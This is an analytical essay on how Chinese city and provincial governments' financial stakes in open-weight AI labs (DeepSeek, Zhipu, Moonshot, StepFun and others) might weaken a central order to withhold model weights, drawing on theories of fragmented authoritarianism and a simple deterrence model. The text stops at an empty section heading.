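# Local governments' stakes in Chinese open-weight AI labs and the force of central orders to withhold model weights

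## Open-weight labs and the levels of the Chinese state

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and the best known of these companies are in Hangzhou, Beijing and Shanghai. The local governments there invest in the companies, house them and advertise their success. If the national leadership ordered one of these companies to withhold a model's weights, the order would conflict with interests that the local governments have built up over several years. Chinese local governments have often softened central orders that hurt them. Whether they could soften this one depends partly on the technology and partly on how the Chinese state is organized.

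### What it means to publish weights

A language model is physically a very large file of numbers called weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) defines weights as the parameters that determine what the model puts out in response to an input. During training, the developer repeatedly feeds the model text, measures how far its predictions miss, and adjusts the weights slightly. This takes a great deal of computing. After training, the weights stay fixed, and running the model means passing an input through them. V4.1-Flash, from the Hangzhou company DeepSeek, has 552 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the file is about 550 gigabytes. It fits on an ordinary hard disk, but running the model takes a server with specialised chips.

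Most people use such models through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Either way, the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can see the requests, refuse some of them, cut off a customer, or replace the model at short notice. In September 2026 DeepSeek (2026) announced that from the 14th it would route every API request for its older V4-Pro model to V4.1-Flash. Customers who depended on the API had no say, but DeepSeek counts V4 among the models it has open-sourced, and anyone who had saved its weights could keep running it.

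To publish weights, a developer uploads the file to a hosting site, usually the American platform Hugging Face, under a licence. DeepSeek released the October version of V4.1-Flash there under the MIT licence, which lets people copy, change and resell what they download. Developers often open the API first and upload the weights later. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, put its flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. The weights were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). For about twelve days, the public could use the model while Moonshot could still have withheld the weights, an option it lost once it uploaded them.

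Deleting a model's weights from Hugging Face stops new downloads from that page but does not affect copies on private disks, at cloud companies or on other sites. The holders of those copies are licensed to share them, and many live outside Chinese jurisdiction. They also modify the models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face alone. According to the paper, neither the original developer nor the regulator can see where the files went once people have modified and shared them.

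A senior engineer at Zhipu, another Beijing lab, told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computing power to run them at a dangerous scale and the United States, which has that power, already has stronger models. That may be right about the harm a release does today, but a regulator who has decided to stop a release must still act before the upload. A day later, the regulator can punish the company and block its next model but can't recall the published one. Late enforcement works better against polluting factories, because an inspector who shuts one down a month late can still prevent most of the pollution.

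Chinese officials usually say "open source" (*kaiyuan*) rather than "open weights". Strictly defined, open source also includes the training data and code, but few developers anywhere release those, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out. Official statements about open-source AI therefore mostly concern models whose developers have released only the weights and some of the code.

### Centre, province, city, district

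Scholars of Chinese politics use "the centre" for the national Party leadership, the State Council (the cabinet) and the national ministries. Journalists and analysts often write "Beijing" instead, as Cheung and Wang do in their title. This can be confusing, because the city of Beijing also has a municipal government, with its own budget and favourite companies.

Mainland China has 31 provincial-level units directly below the central government: 22 provinces, five autonomous regions for ethnic minorities, and four cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing). The constitution provides for such cities, which report directly to the State Council. By custom, the Party secretaries of Beijing and Shanghai also sit on the Politburo, the body of about two dozen people at the top of the Party, so they outrank most ministers.

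Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, has over twelve million people and two of the country's most important AI developers. Like some other large cities, it has "sub-provincial" status, which gives its leaders a higher grade than ordinary mayors but still places them under the province. An instruction sent down the territorial hierarchy therefore passes through one provincial-rank government to reach a Beijing lab, and through a province and then a city to reach a Hangzhou lab.

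City districts also fund AI. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian compared more than 6,000 filings in the national registers of generative AI with local subsidy programmes. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward for AI models from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025, and Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for large foundation models. Qian also found that Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Jiangsu and Zhejiang account for over 80 per cent of the models that companies develop and deploy. The filings count small applications along with frontier models, so they are a poor measure of quality. They suggest that a central order on weights would have to win compliance from only a handful of local governments, though these are among the richest in the country.

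### Whom a local office answers to

Zhejiang province's Department of Commerce carries out national trade rules, including the licensing of certain technology exports, under the direction of the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM). It is also part of the provincial government, which pays its staff and nominates its director. Chinese officials call the chain of command that runs down from a ministry *tiao* (vertical lines) and the authority of the government in each place *kuai* (territorial lines), and the Zhejiang department is subject to both.

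In most economic fields, a provincial department answers more to its provincial government than to the ministry above it. National law places the department under the unified leadership of the provincial government. The ministry provides guidance or leadership, depending on the statutes in its field, and in most economic fields it provides guidance. A ministry and a province also hold the same rank, so MOFCOM cannot simply command the governor of Zhejiang. If they disagree, a higher authority has to settle it.

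Suppose MOFCOM wrote to the department that a Hangzhou lab must not publish its next model. The director would have instructions from the ministry, but the province would control the director's career. If provincial leaders disliked the order, the department might ask for clarification, read the text narrowly, or take no action for two weeks. These are all ordinary bureaucratic behaviour, and two weeks is longer than Moonshot took between opening its API and uploading its weights. Political scientists call this general pattern fragmented authoritarianism, in which authority below the very top is so divided that agencies and localities make and carry out policy by bargaining.

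The director has much less discretion when the order comes from the Party leadership, because the provincial leaders and the ministry then receive the same instruction. Some local offices also have only one superior. Hangzhou's customs office, for example, takes its orders and budget from the national customs administration rather than the city, though model weights leave the country over the internet and don't pass through customs. A ministry can also bypass the provincial office and deal directly with a company. Cheung and Wang, citing a Reuters report, write that MOFCOM has already called in Alibaba, Zhipu and ByteDance to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

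### The labs and what they release

DeepSeek grew out of a Hangzhou hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight reasoning model. Hangzhou's other major developer is the Qwen team of Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company. Beijing has Moonshot and Zhipu. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, is a spin-off from Tsinghua University and has state bodies among its shareholders. Shanghai has the startups MiniMax and StepFun, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing powerful open models at the end of 2025.

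By late 2026 the labs' release practices had begun to diverge. Moonshot still publishes its best models. Willison reported in October that Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the index of the evaluator Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Zhipu published a smaller model in August, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). DeepSeek's practice is less clear. V4.1-Flash is the smallest model in its new family, but it beats the previous flagship on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. A larger V4.1-Pro appeared to be in limited testing in early November, according to 快科技's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a Chinese technology news report that rests largely on one developer's private test of 50 tasks.

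Alibaba, by contrast, withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, a model of 2.4 trillion parameters that it launched on 16 November. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) reports that Alibaba promised smaller versions of the series soon, but gives no date for them. Cheung and Wang note that Alibaba had already held back Qwen 3 Max, so the decision was less of a break with earlier Qwen flagships than Stan (2026) presents it as in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

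| Developer | City | Release practice |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Hangzhou | V4.1-Flash open (October 2026); V4.1-Pro not yet launched in early November (快科技) |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Hangzhou | Flagship Qwen4-Max closed (November 2026); smaller versions promised (Bloomberg) |
| Moonshot | Beijing | Flagship Kimi K3.1 Pro open (November 2026) (TechNode) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Beijing | GLM-5.3-Flash open (August 2026) (TechNode); main GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6 models open in 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) |
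| MiniMax | Shanghai | Main models open in 2025; position in late 2026 uncertain |
| StepFun | Shanghai | Main models open in 2025; position in late 2026 uncertain |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai | Research models open in 2025; position in late 2026 uncertain |

A Chinese lab may keep a model closed without any state involvement. Chinese media reports summarised by Cheung and Wang described a quarrel inside Alibaba in January 2026, in which engineers wanted to release the weights in full while management cared more about income from the API. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Zhipu's flagship was closed in 2024, but the company changed course after seeing how openness had helped DeepSeek's reputation. A lab that earns its money from an API may want to withhold its best model anyway, and would then put up little resistance to a central order to do so, whatever the city government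 wanted.

### The question, and a different one

A withholding order here means a central instruction that a lab must not publish a model's weights, which may take the form of a regulation, a refused licence or a telephone call. Local interests could affect such an order in three ways. They could dilute it, so that it covers fewer models than its drafters intended or exempts most releases. They could delay it, or they could defeat it, so that the lab publishes a model the order plainly covers. Delay is the mildest of these outcomes for most policies, but if the lab publishes the weights before a delayed order takes effect, the order is defeated for that model.

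The central government seems not to have decided yet whether it wants to issue such an order. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next heading was security and controllability, and concludes that the government has yet to decide how to balance these with openness, although some observers took Xi's line as settled policy. In October MOFCOM proposed requiring prior approval for exports of frontier AI, with automatic approval for open-source technology, according to Brand and Lambert (2026) in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*.

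Cheung and Wang list several reasons the centre has of its own to favour open weights: outside developers improve the models for free, which helps a country short of computing power; domestic chipmakers can tune their products to a published model; and ministries, banks and the army can run one offline on secret data. As long as those reasons prevail, the centre and the cities want roughly the same thing, so the steady flow of releases from Hangzhou and Beijing is not evidence that local governments can resist the centre on this subject. When Moonshot uploaded the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, national policy still allowed it.

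## The theory of fragmented authority and the conditions under which it applies

Political scientists built the theory of fragmented authoritarianism largely on interviews. Before the 1980s, most foreign scholars of China relied on published documents and conversations with refugees, and many explained policy simply by what the top leaders wanted. Once the economic ministries gave researchers access, they could ask officials how decisions were made. Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg drew on such interviews in *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of the energy sector. In one of their cases, the Three Gorges dam on the Yangtze, the water ministry wanted the dam for flood control, while Sichuan province, upstream, would have to relocate people from land the reservoir would flood. Neither could overrule the other, and the argument lasted for decades.

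### Bargaining and its limits

*Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (Lieberthal and Lampton 1992) gave the thesis its standard form. The top leaders hold great power, but below them a policy usually needs the agreement of several bodies, none of which can command the others. The market reforms that began in the late 1970s loosened the system further. Localities came to control money outside the central budget, so they depended less on pleasing their superiors. Leaders also became less likely to purge or demote people for backing a proposal that lost, and officials argued harder for their own projects. The result was bargaining over resources between units that could each block the other.

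The same volume sets limits on the thesis. The evidence for bargaining came almost entirely from the economic bureaucracies, one of six groups into which Lieberthal and Lampton divide the state. Contributors who studied personnel, schools and the army found much less bargaining. In the army, the push for advanced weapons seemed to have strengthened the central bodies. No scholar had enough access to the police and intelligence services to say much about them. The editors concluded that officials tend to bargain where tangible resources are at stake, each side needs the other, and the rules are unsettled.

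It is hard to say which of the six groups would handle a withholding order. A model is a commercial product, and its maker deals mostly with economic departments. But the Cyberspace Administration (CAC), which regulates chatbots, grew out of the propaganda system. If the leadership came to see frontier models as something like weapons, the security services would probably take an interest too. The evidence from energy ministries in the 1980s would then be a poor guide.

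Officials can also weaken a policy without bargaining over it. In the 1992 volume, Melanie Manion describes a campaign to make elderly officials retire. Mid-level officials treated a vague or ambivalent policy as no policy and didn't carry it out. Disagreement among the top leaders had a similar effect. Officials complied more when the leadership gave clear, detailed instructions that fitted their other duties. When the top leaders agreed, no law or institution stopped them from imposing a decision or redistributing power.

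People outside the bureaucracy later began to take part in policymaking too. Mertha (2009), in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0*, uses the term policy entrepreneurs for journalists, campaigners and dissenting officials who invest time and reputation in changing a policy. He compares three dam projects in south-west China. In Sichuan, opponents of a dam near a 2,000-year-old irrigation works presented it as a threat to national heritage, almost 200 media outlets covered the story, and the province cancelled the project in August 2003. On the Nu River, campaigners supplied the environmental agency with experts and arguments, and Premier Wen Jiabao suspended a plan for 13 hydropower stations in February 2004. At Pubugou, between 50,000 and 100,000 residents occupied the site to demand better compensation. The authorities blacked out the news, sent in the police and built the dam a year late.

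Mertha then looked for a case in foreign trade, where he expected outsiders to have little influence. In 2001 Huang Fajing, a cigarette lighter manufacturer in Wenzhou, Zhejiang, learned that the European Union was planning child-safety rules for cheap lighters. Officials told him that lighters were not strategically important. He paid for a conference himself, invited the press, and presented the rules as another foreign attempt to hold China back. A new commerce ministry bureau that needed a first case took up his cause, and the EU eventually adopted technical criteria that made its price threshold largely ineffective.

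A famous Hangzhou lab has far better access to officials than Huang, a lighter maker, had. But Huang was asking the central government to fight a foreign regulator, which is easier than defying the central government. In each of Mertha's successes, some part of the state sided with the policy entrepreneurs, but at Pubugou residents confronted the state directly and lost. Chinese journalists also had more freedom to report in the early 2000s than they have now.

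### What local officials are rewarded for

Bargaining doesn't explain what scholars call selective implementation, in which the same county strictly enforces one central order and ignores another. *Selective policy implementation in rural China* (O'Brien and Li, 1999) found that village and township officials enforced unpopular policies, pressing people to pay taxes, accept cremation and have fewer children, but ignored the rules against taking too much money from villagers or using force on them. They did this because of how their superiors judged them. Each level of the state manages the officials one level below, and it can count births and tax receipts much more easily than it can measure restraint.

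*State Capacity and Local Agent Control in China* (Edin 2003) shows how counties judged township leaders. Edin spent seven months in 12 counties in Jiangsu, Shandong and Zhejiang between 1996 and 1999 and conducted about 150 interviews. Township leaders signed yearly contracts with the county that ranked their targets. Soft targets mattered little. Hard targets were mostly economic. One Shandong township had to produce 700 million yuan of industrial output, and its leaders' bonuses depended partly on such figures. Targets with veto power ranked highest, and a leader who missed one lost credit for all other achievements that year. Family planning and social order had this status everywhere, and one Zhejiang county counted a demonstration of more than 50 people as a failure to keep social order.

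Edin concludes from this that the central state had not grown weak. It could get what it wanted on its few highest priorities, and many of the policies that failed did so because they conflicted with those priorities. If she is right, the centre would give a withholding order the most force by making "no unauthorised releases" a veto target for the leaders of Hangzhou and Beijing city. Her evidence comes from townships, though, and those city leaders rank several levels higher, where superiors weigh politics more heavily.

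Researchers disagree about whether economic growth itself earns officials promotion. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou 2005) found that, among top provincial leaders from 1979 to 1995, those whose provinces performed well economically were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their posts. Many economists concluded that China grew because the Party ran a tournament in which provinces competed and the winning leaders moved up. But *Getting Ahead in the Communist Party* (Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu 2012) found that ties to top leaders raised an official's rank in the Party's Central Committee, and found no sign that growth did. Pierre Landry and colleagues found that performance counts for more in counties than in provinces.

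If promotion depends mainly on economic growth, the Party secretary of Hangzhou has a personal reason to protect a successful AI company, but if it depends more on patrons, he has one to do what the leadership asks. The later studies suggest that patrons matter more at higher ranks, so a district official may care more about a lab's releases than the provincial leader above him does.

In *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, Chenggang Xu (2011) describes a system he calls regionally decentralised authoritarianism, in which local governments run most of the economy and compete with one another, while the centre appoints and removes their leaders. The centre can therefore take back a locality's freedom without changing any law. But outsiders whom the centre trusts may lack the knowledge and connections to govern a province well. *Loyalists, Localists, and Legibility*,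 by Bulman and Jaros, examines this dilemma with data on provincial leadership teams.

### Recentralisation under Xi Jinping

Most of this research describes China before Xi Jinping took over the Party in 2012. Xi regards fragmentation as a problem to fix. Perry (2024), in *China's Governance in the "New Era" of Xi Jinping*, calls his aim "fused authoritarianism", meaning a disciplined Party under a single leader in place of quarrelling agencies. Xi chairs many of the central commissions, which are Party bodies that settle disputes among ministries and provinces. A commission can end the kind of deadlock that Lieberthal and Oksenberg found in the energy sector, if its members make time for the dispute.

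Even so, Perry cites a biography of Xi by Alfred Chan, who reports that localities still evade central policies and that Xi often complains of officials "disobeying orders and defying prohibitions". Xi's complaints are weak evidence of how common evasion is, since a leader running a discipline campaign has reasons to complain, but they do suggest that the problem persisted to the end of Xi's first term, where Chan's account stops.

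Researchers who have tested the recentralisation thesis disagree. In *Beyond Fragmentation*, Taylor and Garlick prefer the term "flexible authoritarianism" for foreign policy, meaning that companies and agencies may innovate and make money as long as they stay close to the state's interests. By contrast, Lee Jones and Shahar Hameiri's *Fractured China* found little evidence of a well-planned, coherent strategy even in some highly sensitive areas of foreign policy, according to Lian in *Review*. On the economy, Jaros and Tan argue in *Provincial Power in a Centralizing China* that successive reorganisations have in many ways strengthened the provinces, because central policies and resources reach the cities through them.

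*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026) also provides a rough measurement for AI. It uses an automatic classifier to label how AI-policy documents from 1980 to 2024 change related earlier ones. Changes of direction were more frequent in central documents than in provincial ones, especially under Xi. This fits the view that the centre now sets the course and provinces fill in the details. However, a classifier that uses only published texts cannot detect when a province writes an obedient plan and then ignores it. Overall, the evidence for recentralisation is much stronger for policymaking than for implementation.

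### What researchers have found about AI

*Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh, 2024), the most detailed study of AI policy in the provinces, sorts scholars of central–local relations into three schools. Localists hold that decentralisation has made China a federation in practice. Centralists stress the centre's control over local governments. The tug-of-war school holds that local officials keep testing the limits of what the centre permits. According to the study, scholars now widely apply the fragmented authoritarianism framework to Chinese politics.

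Khanal and colleagues then compared the national AI plan of 2017 with the provincial plans that followed it. The national plan mentions national security eight times. All the provincial plans together mention it four times, and the Beijing city and Shanghai plans don't mention it at all. The provinces went further than the centre on industry. The centre wanted a core AI industry worth 150 billion yuan by 2020, while the provinces that set figures promised a total of 432 billion, including about 112 billion from Beijing city. Jeffrey Ding, writing for the British foundation Nesta, warns against taking such figures at face value, because local governments inflate their plans partly to show the centre that they are complying.

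So the provinces copied the part of the plan that promised growth and left out most of the part about security. This divergence is real, but nobody had to give anything up, because the plan called for what the provinces already wanted to do. Zeng (2020) goes further and describes the national plan as an upgrade of existing local projects, driven by people who wanted resources and had little awareness of geopolitics. That description predates the American controls on advanced chips of October 2022, and an official in charge of AI in Hangzhou is very likely aware of geopolitics today.

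A withholding order would require local governments to restrain an industry, which they have little record of doing. Ma (2024), in *Regulation in pursuit of artificial intelligence (AI) sovereignty*, finds that central regulators both restrict and promote AI, while local regulators only promote it.

Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, argues that the theory of fragmented authority no longer fits the most sensitive technologies. In the hybrid system he describes, local governments keep their freedom where growth and markets dominate, but the Party takes direct control of technologies it regards as strategically vital, including AI. Leaders justify this tighter control by defining a subject as a matter of national security, a process known as securitisation. Bartley dates the change to about 2022, when central planning documents began to stress coordination, and cites a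 July 2025 speech in which Xi criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries.

The article is short, and its main example is semiconductors. China aimed to make 70 per cent of its own chips by 2025 but had reached only about 30 per cent in 2024, so direct control did not achieve the leadership's goal. Chips are a hard test of such control, however, because making them takes money, machines and skill that an order cannot supply, whereas a lab can obey an order to withhold weights simply by not releasing them. As long as the centre permits open releases, nobody can observe whether Bartley's vertical control extends to them.

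### When a central order loses force

The scholars disagree about how centralised China is, but their findings on when localities dilute a central order fit together fairly well. Five conditions favour dilution:

1. The order is vague, or it conflicts with another central priority. Manion's officials ignored unclear instructions, and Edin traces several failures to the centre's own competing goals.
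2. Many agents have to carry it out. More bodies must then agree, and the centre has more places to watch.
3. Superiors can't easily see whether officials comply, as with the rules against squeezing villagers that O'Brien and Li studied.
4. The locality gains a lot by not complying, whether in growth, in revenue or in its leaders' careers.
5. The enforcing office answers to the local government. Edin notes that local monitoring bureaus did, which is partly why higher levels came to rely on villagers' letters of complaint.

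A withholding order meets only some of these conditions. The clearest difference from illegal rare-earth mines and bitcoin farms is that a lab cannot hide an open release, which works only if strangers can find and download the file. There are also few agents, perhaps a dozen important labs in three cities. The local gain may well be large. The enforcer could be local or central. A provincial commerce department answers mainly to its province, while a ministry that summons a lab's managers bypasses the province. The order's clarity would depend on its drafting, and a local official could always cite Xi's praise of open source in July 2026.

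### A simple compliance test

Most of these conditions fit into the standard economic model of deterrence, which Gary Becker applied to crime in 1968. An official complies with an order when

p × S > B

where p is the chance that superiors detect a violation, S is the cost to the official of the sanction, and B is what he gains if the violation goes ahead. Hidden behaviour lowers p, as does an enforcer who reports to the official himself. Vague orders lower S, because superiors find it awkward to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule. The numbers below are invented, and their units have no meaning outside the comparison.

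| Invented case | p | S | B | p × S | Official's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory that discharges waste at night | 0.1 | 50 | 10 | 5 | Ignores the order |
| Public upload of a model's weights | 0.95 | 50 | 10 | 47.5 | Complies |
| Public upload that the centre would probably forgive | 0.95 | 8 | 10 | 7.6 | Ignores the order |

The first two cases have the same sanction and the same gain, and differ only in visibility. The centre would need a sanction above 100 (10 divided by 0.1) to stop the factory, but only just above 10.5 to stop the upload. When detection is nearly certain, compliance depends on whether the centre is willing to impose a sanction larger than the local gain.

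That willingness varies. O'Brien, commenting on work by the sociologist Xueguang Zhou, suggests that scholars take the centre's announcements too seriously. On his reading of Zhou, the centre announces far more policies than anyone could carry out, and the system depends on officials ignoring many of them without being punished. An official facing a withholding order would therefore try to find out whether the leadership meant it. The third row of the table shows what happens if the official decides the leadership didn't mean it.

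The test also treats the official as the person who decides, but it is the lab that uploads the file. Wu (2025), in *Techno-Federalism*, puts industry self-governance at the centre of how both China and the United States regulate AI, and a lab has its own p, S and B. City governments mostly influence AI companies with money rather than commands, according to *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, so a mayor who wanted to stop a release might have little to use except a threat to cut subsidies. A mayor who welcomed the release could say afterwards that nobody had told him, and although the upload would be public, the centre might never learn what he knew. A veto target of the kind Edin describes removes that excuse, because it holds the leader responsible for the result whether or not he knew.

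The test also does not account for the number of labs. If five labs each independently had a 5 per cent chance of publishing a forbidden model in a given year (again, an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, so one release would defeat the order for that model even if the other four labs complied.

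Finally, the official in the model can only comply or defy, but most officials in the bargaining literature instead ask for a narrower definition, a later date or an exemption for a local company. If the centre agrees, the city keeps all of B and does not risk S.

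## How city and provincial money reaches the labs

In the compliance test, B is what a local official gains if a lab publishes a model against orders, and part of that gain is financial. Chinese cities buy shares in AI companies, pay part of their computing bills, offer them cheap offices, buy their products and help them recruit. A city's financial stake varies greatly from lab to lab. Six cities, including their districts, held about 15 per cent of Zhipu when it went public, while Hangzhou has no known shareholding in DeepSeek.

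### Funds and state companies that buy shares

The largest sums go into shares. A city can buy them through a state-owned company or through a government guidance fund, which is a state-sponsored investment fund meant to steer industry. Guidance funds are usually limited partnerships, in which limited partners supply the money and a general partner manages it. Beijing city's AI industry fund, for example, gets 99 per cent of its capital from the municipal guidance fund. It has two general partners, one owned by the city and the other controlled by the venture capital firm Qiming. Zhuhai, in Guangdong province, invests through the state-owned conglomerate Huafa.

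The lab gets cash that it doesn't have to repay on a schedule, and the city gets a share of any rise in the company's value. For now, that share is worth more to the city than tax on the lab's profits, because the lab often has none. Zhipu, for example, had revenue of 312.4 million yuan in 2024 and lost more than nine times that amount.

Cities also commonly want some of the money to be spent locally. In October 2024, Zhipu set up a subsidiary in Tianjin with registered capital of 950 million yuan. That December, a fund financed mostly by Tianjin's Wuqing district completed an investment of exactly 950 million yuan in Zhipu. The match is probably not a coincidence, although Zhipu's prospectus does not connect the two. Zhipu has at least one subsidiary in each of the six cities whose funds bought its shares.

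Government-linked investors made fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook data reported by Fortune (2026). These figures combine national and local investors.

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (2024), by Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compares the AI firms that government and private venture funds in China chose to back. By the paper's count, government funds put about $184 billion into more than 9,600 AI firms between 2000 and 2023. This money was spread more widely across the country than private money. It also went to firms that had looked weaker beforehand, yet these firms then grew faster than the ones private funds had picked. Private investors tended to follow the government funds, especially into weak-looking firms backed by a fund from their home town.

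One explanation is that local officials know things about local firms that a distant investor cannot easily learn. But a firm with a government shareholder may grow faster because it can win government contracts more easily, and a comparison of this kind can't fully separate the two explanations. The data also end in 2023, before most of the city investments in today's leading labs.

### Zhipu's city shareholders

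Zhipu is the best-documented case because it had to disclose its shareholders in the prospectus for its January 2026 Hong Kong listing. The table shows the local state investors identifiable from the prospectus, what they paid, and what they held immediately after the listing.

| Government behind the money | Investor | Paid (million yuan) | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wuqing district, Tianjin | Haihe Fuxin Youda Fund | 950 | 3.57% |
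| Haidian district, Beijing | Zhongguancun Science City fund | 500 | 1.88% |
| Beijing city | AI industry fund | 400 | 1.81% |
| Daxing district, Beijing | Daxing Industrial Fund | 300 | 1.13% |
| Pudong district, Shanghai | Zhihui Linghang | 500 | 1.88% |
| Zhuhai | Zhuhai Huafa | 500 | 1.88% |
| Hangzhou | Hangzhou Chengtou Industrial Fund | 350 | 1.31% |
| Shangcheng district, Hangzhou | Shangcheng Linghang | 100 | 0.38% |
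| Chengdu High-tech Zone | High-tech Orinno | 300 | 1.13% |

Together these investors paid 3.9 billion yuan, nearly half of the 8.36 billion that Zhipu raised before it went public. They provided about 85 per cent of the money in its last private round, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025. During that round, in January 2025, the United States put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts the sale of American technology to the companies on it. Slightly less than the full 3.9 billion was local state money, because other investors supplied about a third of the Tianjin fund.

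The prospectus mostly confirms the 2025 press reports, with some corrections. In March 2025, Zhang (2025) reported in *Zhipu AI Secures Over US$ 138 Million in Strategic Funding* that two Hangzhou state investors had joined a round of more than 1 billion yuan, and described it as the city's first state investment in large AI models. Hangzhou and its district put in 450 million yuan, less than half of the round. The prospectus also confirms the 500 million yuan from Zhuhai reported in The Standard's *US blacklisted Zhipu AI gets fresh funding from Chinese state firm*.

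Zhang (2025) reported in July 2025 that two Shanghai state companies, Pudong Venture Capital Group and Zhangjiang Group, had led a 1 billion yuan investment in Zhipu and completed the first tranche. Zhipu's prospectus shows only 500 million yuan from the Pudong fund, so Shanghai had apparently paid half of the announced sum by the time Zhipu listed. The deal also included a plan to build AI infrastructure in Shanghai with two other companies.

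Some of Zhipu's other shareholders are harder to classify. The Social Security Zhongguancun Innovation Fund, which held 1.52 per cent, is named after Beijing's technology district, but it counts as national because 98 per cent of its money comes from the national pension reserve. A Hunan provincial agency ultimately owns the manager of another fund, which held 1.87 per cent, but the manager supplied only about 4 per cent of that fund's capital. Neither fund is in the table.

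Zhipu does not fit the pattern that Beraja and colleagues found. The investors in the table bought in from late 2024 onwards, after Meituan, Ant Group and Tencent, when Zhipu was worth at least 12 billion yuan. Only one of the six cities was its home town. The cities were investing in a company that already looked successful, and they seem to have been competing with one another for a part of it.

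### The other labs in Shanghai and Beijing

MiniMax also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. The shareholders named first in its filing to the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX) are mainly private. Alibaba held about 15 per cent, the games company miHoYo 7 per cent, and the investors IDG Capital and Tencent about 3 per cent each. The parent company is registered in the Cayman Islands. The two founders own shares that carry ten votes per share, so they can outvote all the other shareholders on most questions. If Shanghai's state funds own part of MiniMax, they can have very little formal influence over it.

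StepFun is much closer to the Shanghai government. Its investors include municipal and district government funds, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*, but the sizes of their stakes are not public. In early 2026, Shanghai Pudong Venture Capital, a local investor, joined a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan alongside Tencent and the private equity arm of China Life, a national state insurer, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

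By May 2026 StepFun was close to raising almost $2.5 billion more, largely from electronics companies such as ZTE, according to Yicai's *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion*. KrASIA's *StepFun nears USD 2.5 billion pre-IPO round as industrial investors join* reports that the Hong Kong government also has a stake, through its investment company, which had backed no other developer of foundation models. Each new round shrinks Shanghai's share unless the city buys more.

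State money has already changed StepFun's legal structure. The company used to have an offshore structure involving the Cayman Islands, but two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that it had decided a mainland one was more suitable because state investors back it so heavily. A mainland parent company is directly subject to Chinese company law and national regulators, so a side effect of Shanghai's investment is that the central government can more easily exert authority over StepFun.

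Less is known about Moonshot's shareholders. Alibaba disclosed in 2024 that it had bought about 36 per cent of the company for roughly $800 million, though later funding rounds will have reduced that share. It is unclear whether Beijing's city funds own any of Moonshot, or how much. Their stake matters because Moonshot publishes its best models and would be among the first labs affected by a withholding order.

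### Computing, offices, contracts and staff

Cities also support labs without buying shares. With a computing voucher, a lab rents processors from an approved data centre and the city pays part of the bill. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. The vouchers reduce what is usually one of a lab's largest costs and keep local data centres busy.

Districts and industrial parks generally provide the help with rent and land. According to The Diplomat, parks in Hangzhou offer startups subsidised rent and land, lower taxes and help with hiring. In return, the city hopes for a cluster of companies that hire from one another and attract more. The city has had some success. The games company Game Science moved part of its operations to a Hangzhou park in 2018, and its founder named local policy support as a key reason.

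The Diplomat presents DeepSeek as another product of this system and reports that the company's district houses tens of thousands of technology startups, but it names no grant or subsidy that DeepSeek received. With a rich parent company, DeepSeek may have found the universities and the supply of engineers more useful than cheap rent.

Local governments are also customers. In its filing summary for HKEX, Zhipu lists public bodies among its clients and gives the example of models for municipal public transport, which monitor bus traffic and estimate arrival times. In return for the service, the lab gets revenue and a client it can show to others. Procurement probably ties a city less closely to a lab that publishes its weights, because the city can run the model on its own servers without buying anything from the developer.

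Talent grants mostly go to individuals. Cities pay allowances or help with housing to attract graduates and senior researchers, which makes it easier for labs to hire without raising salaries. The city gains skilled residents who pay tax there, and it keeps some of that gain even if they leave the lab for another local employer.

This local support matters a great deal to a startup with twenty employees but much less to the leading labs, which are now too rich for most local subsidies to affect their decisions. Hangzhou's reward of 50 million yuan for a large foundation model is about one-thousandth of the roughly 50 billion yuan that DeepSeek raised in June 2026. Threatening to withdraw such a reward would give a mayor little influence over whether DeepSeek publishes or withholds a model.

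### What Beijing city would lose if Zhipu's value fell

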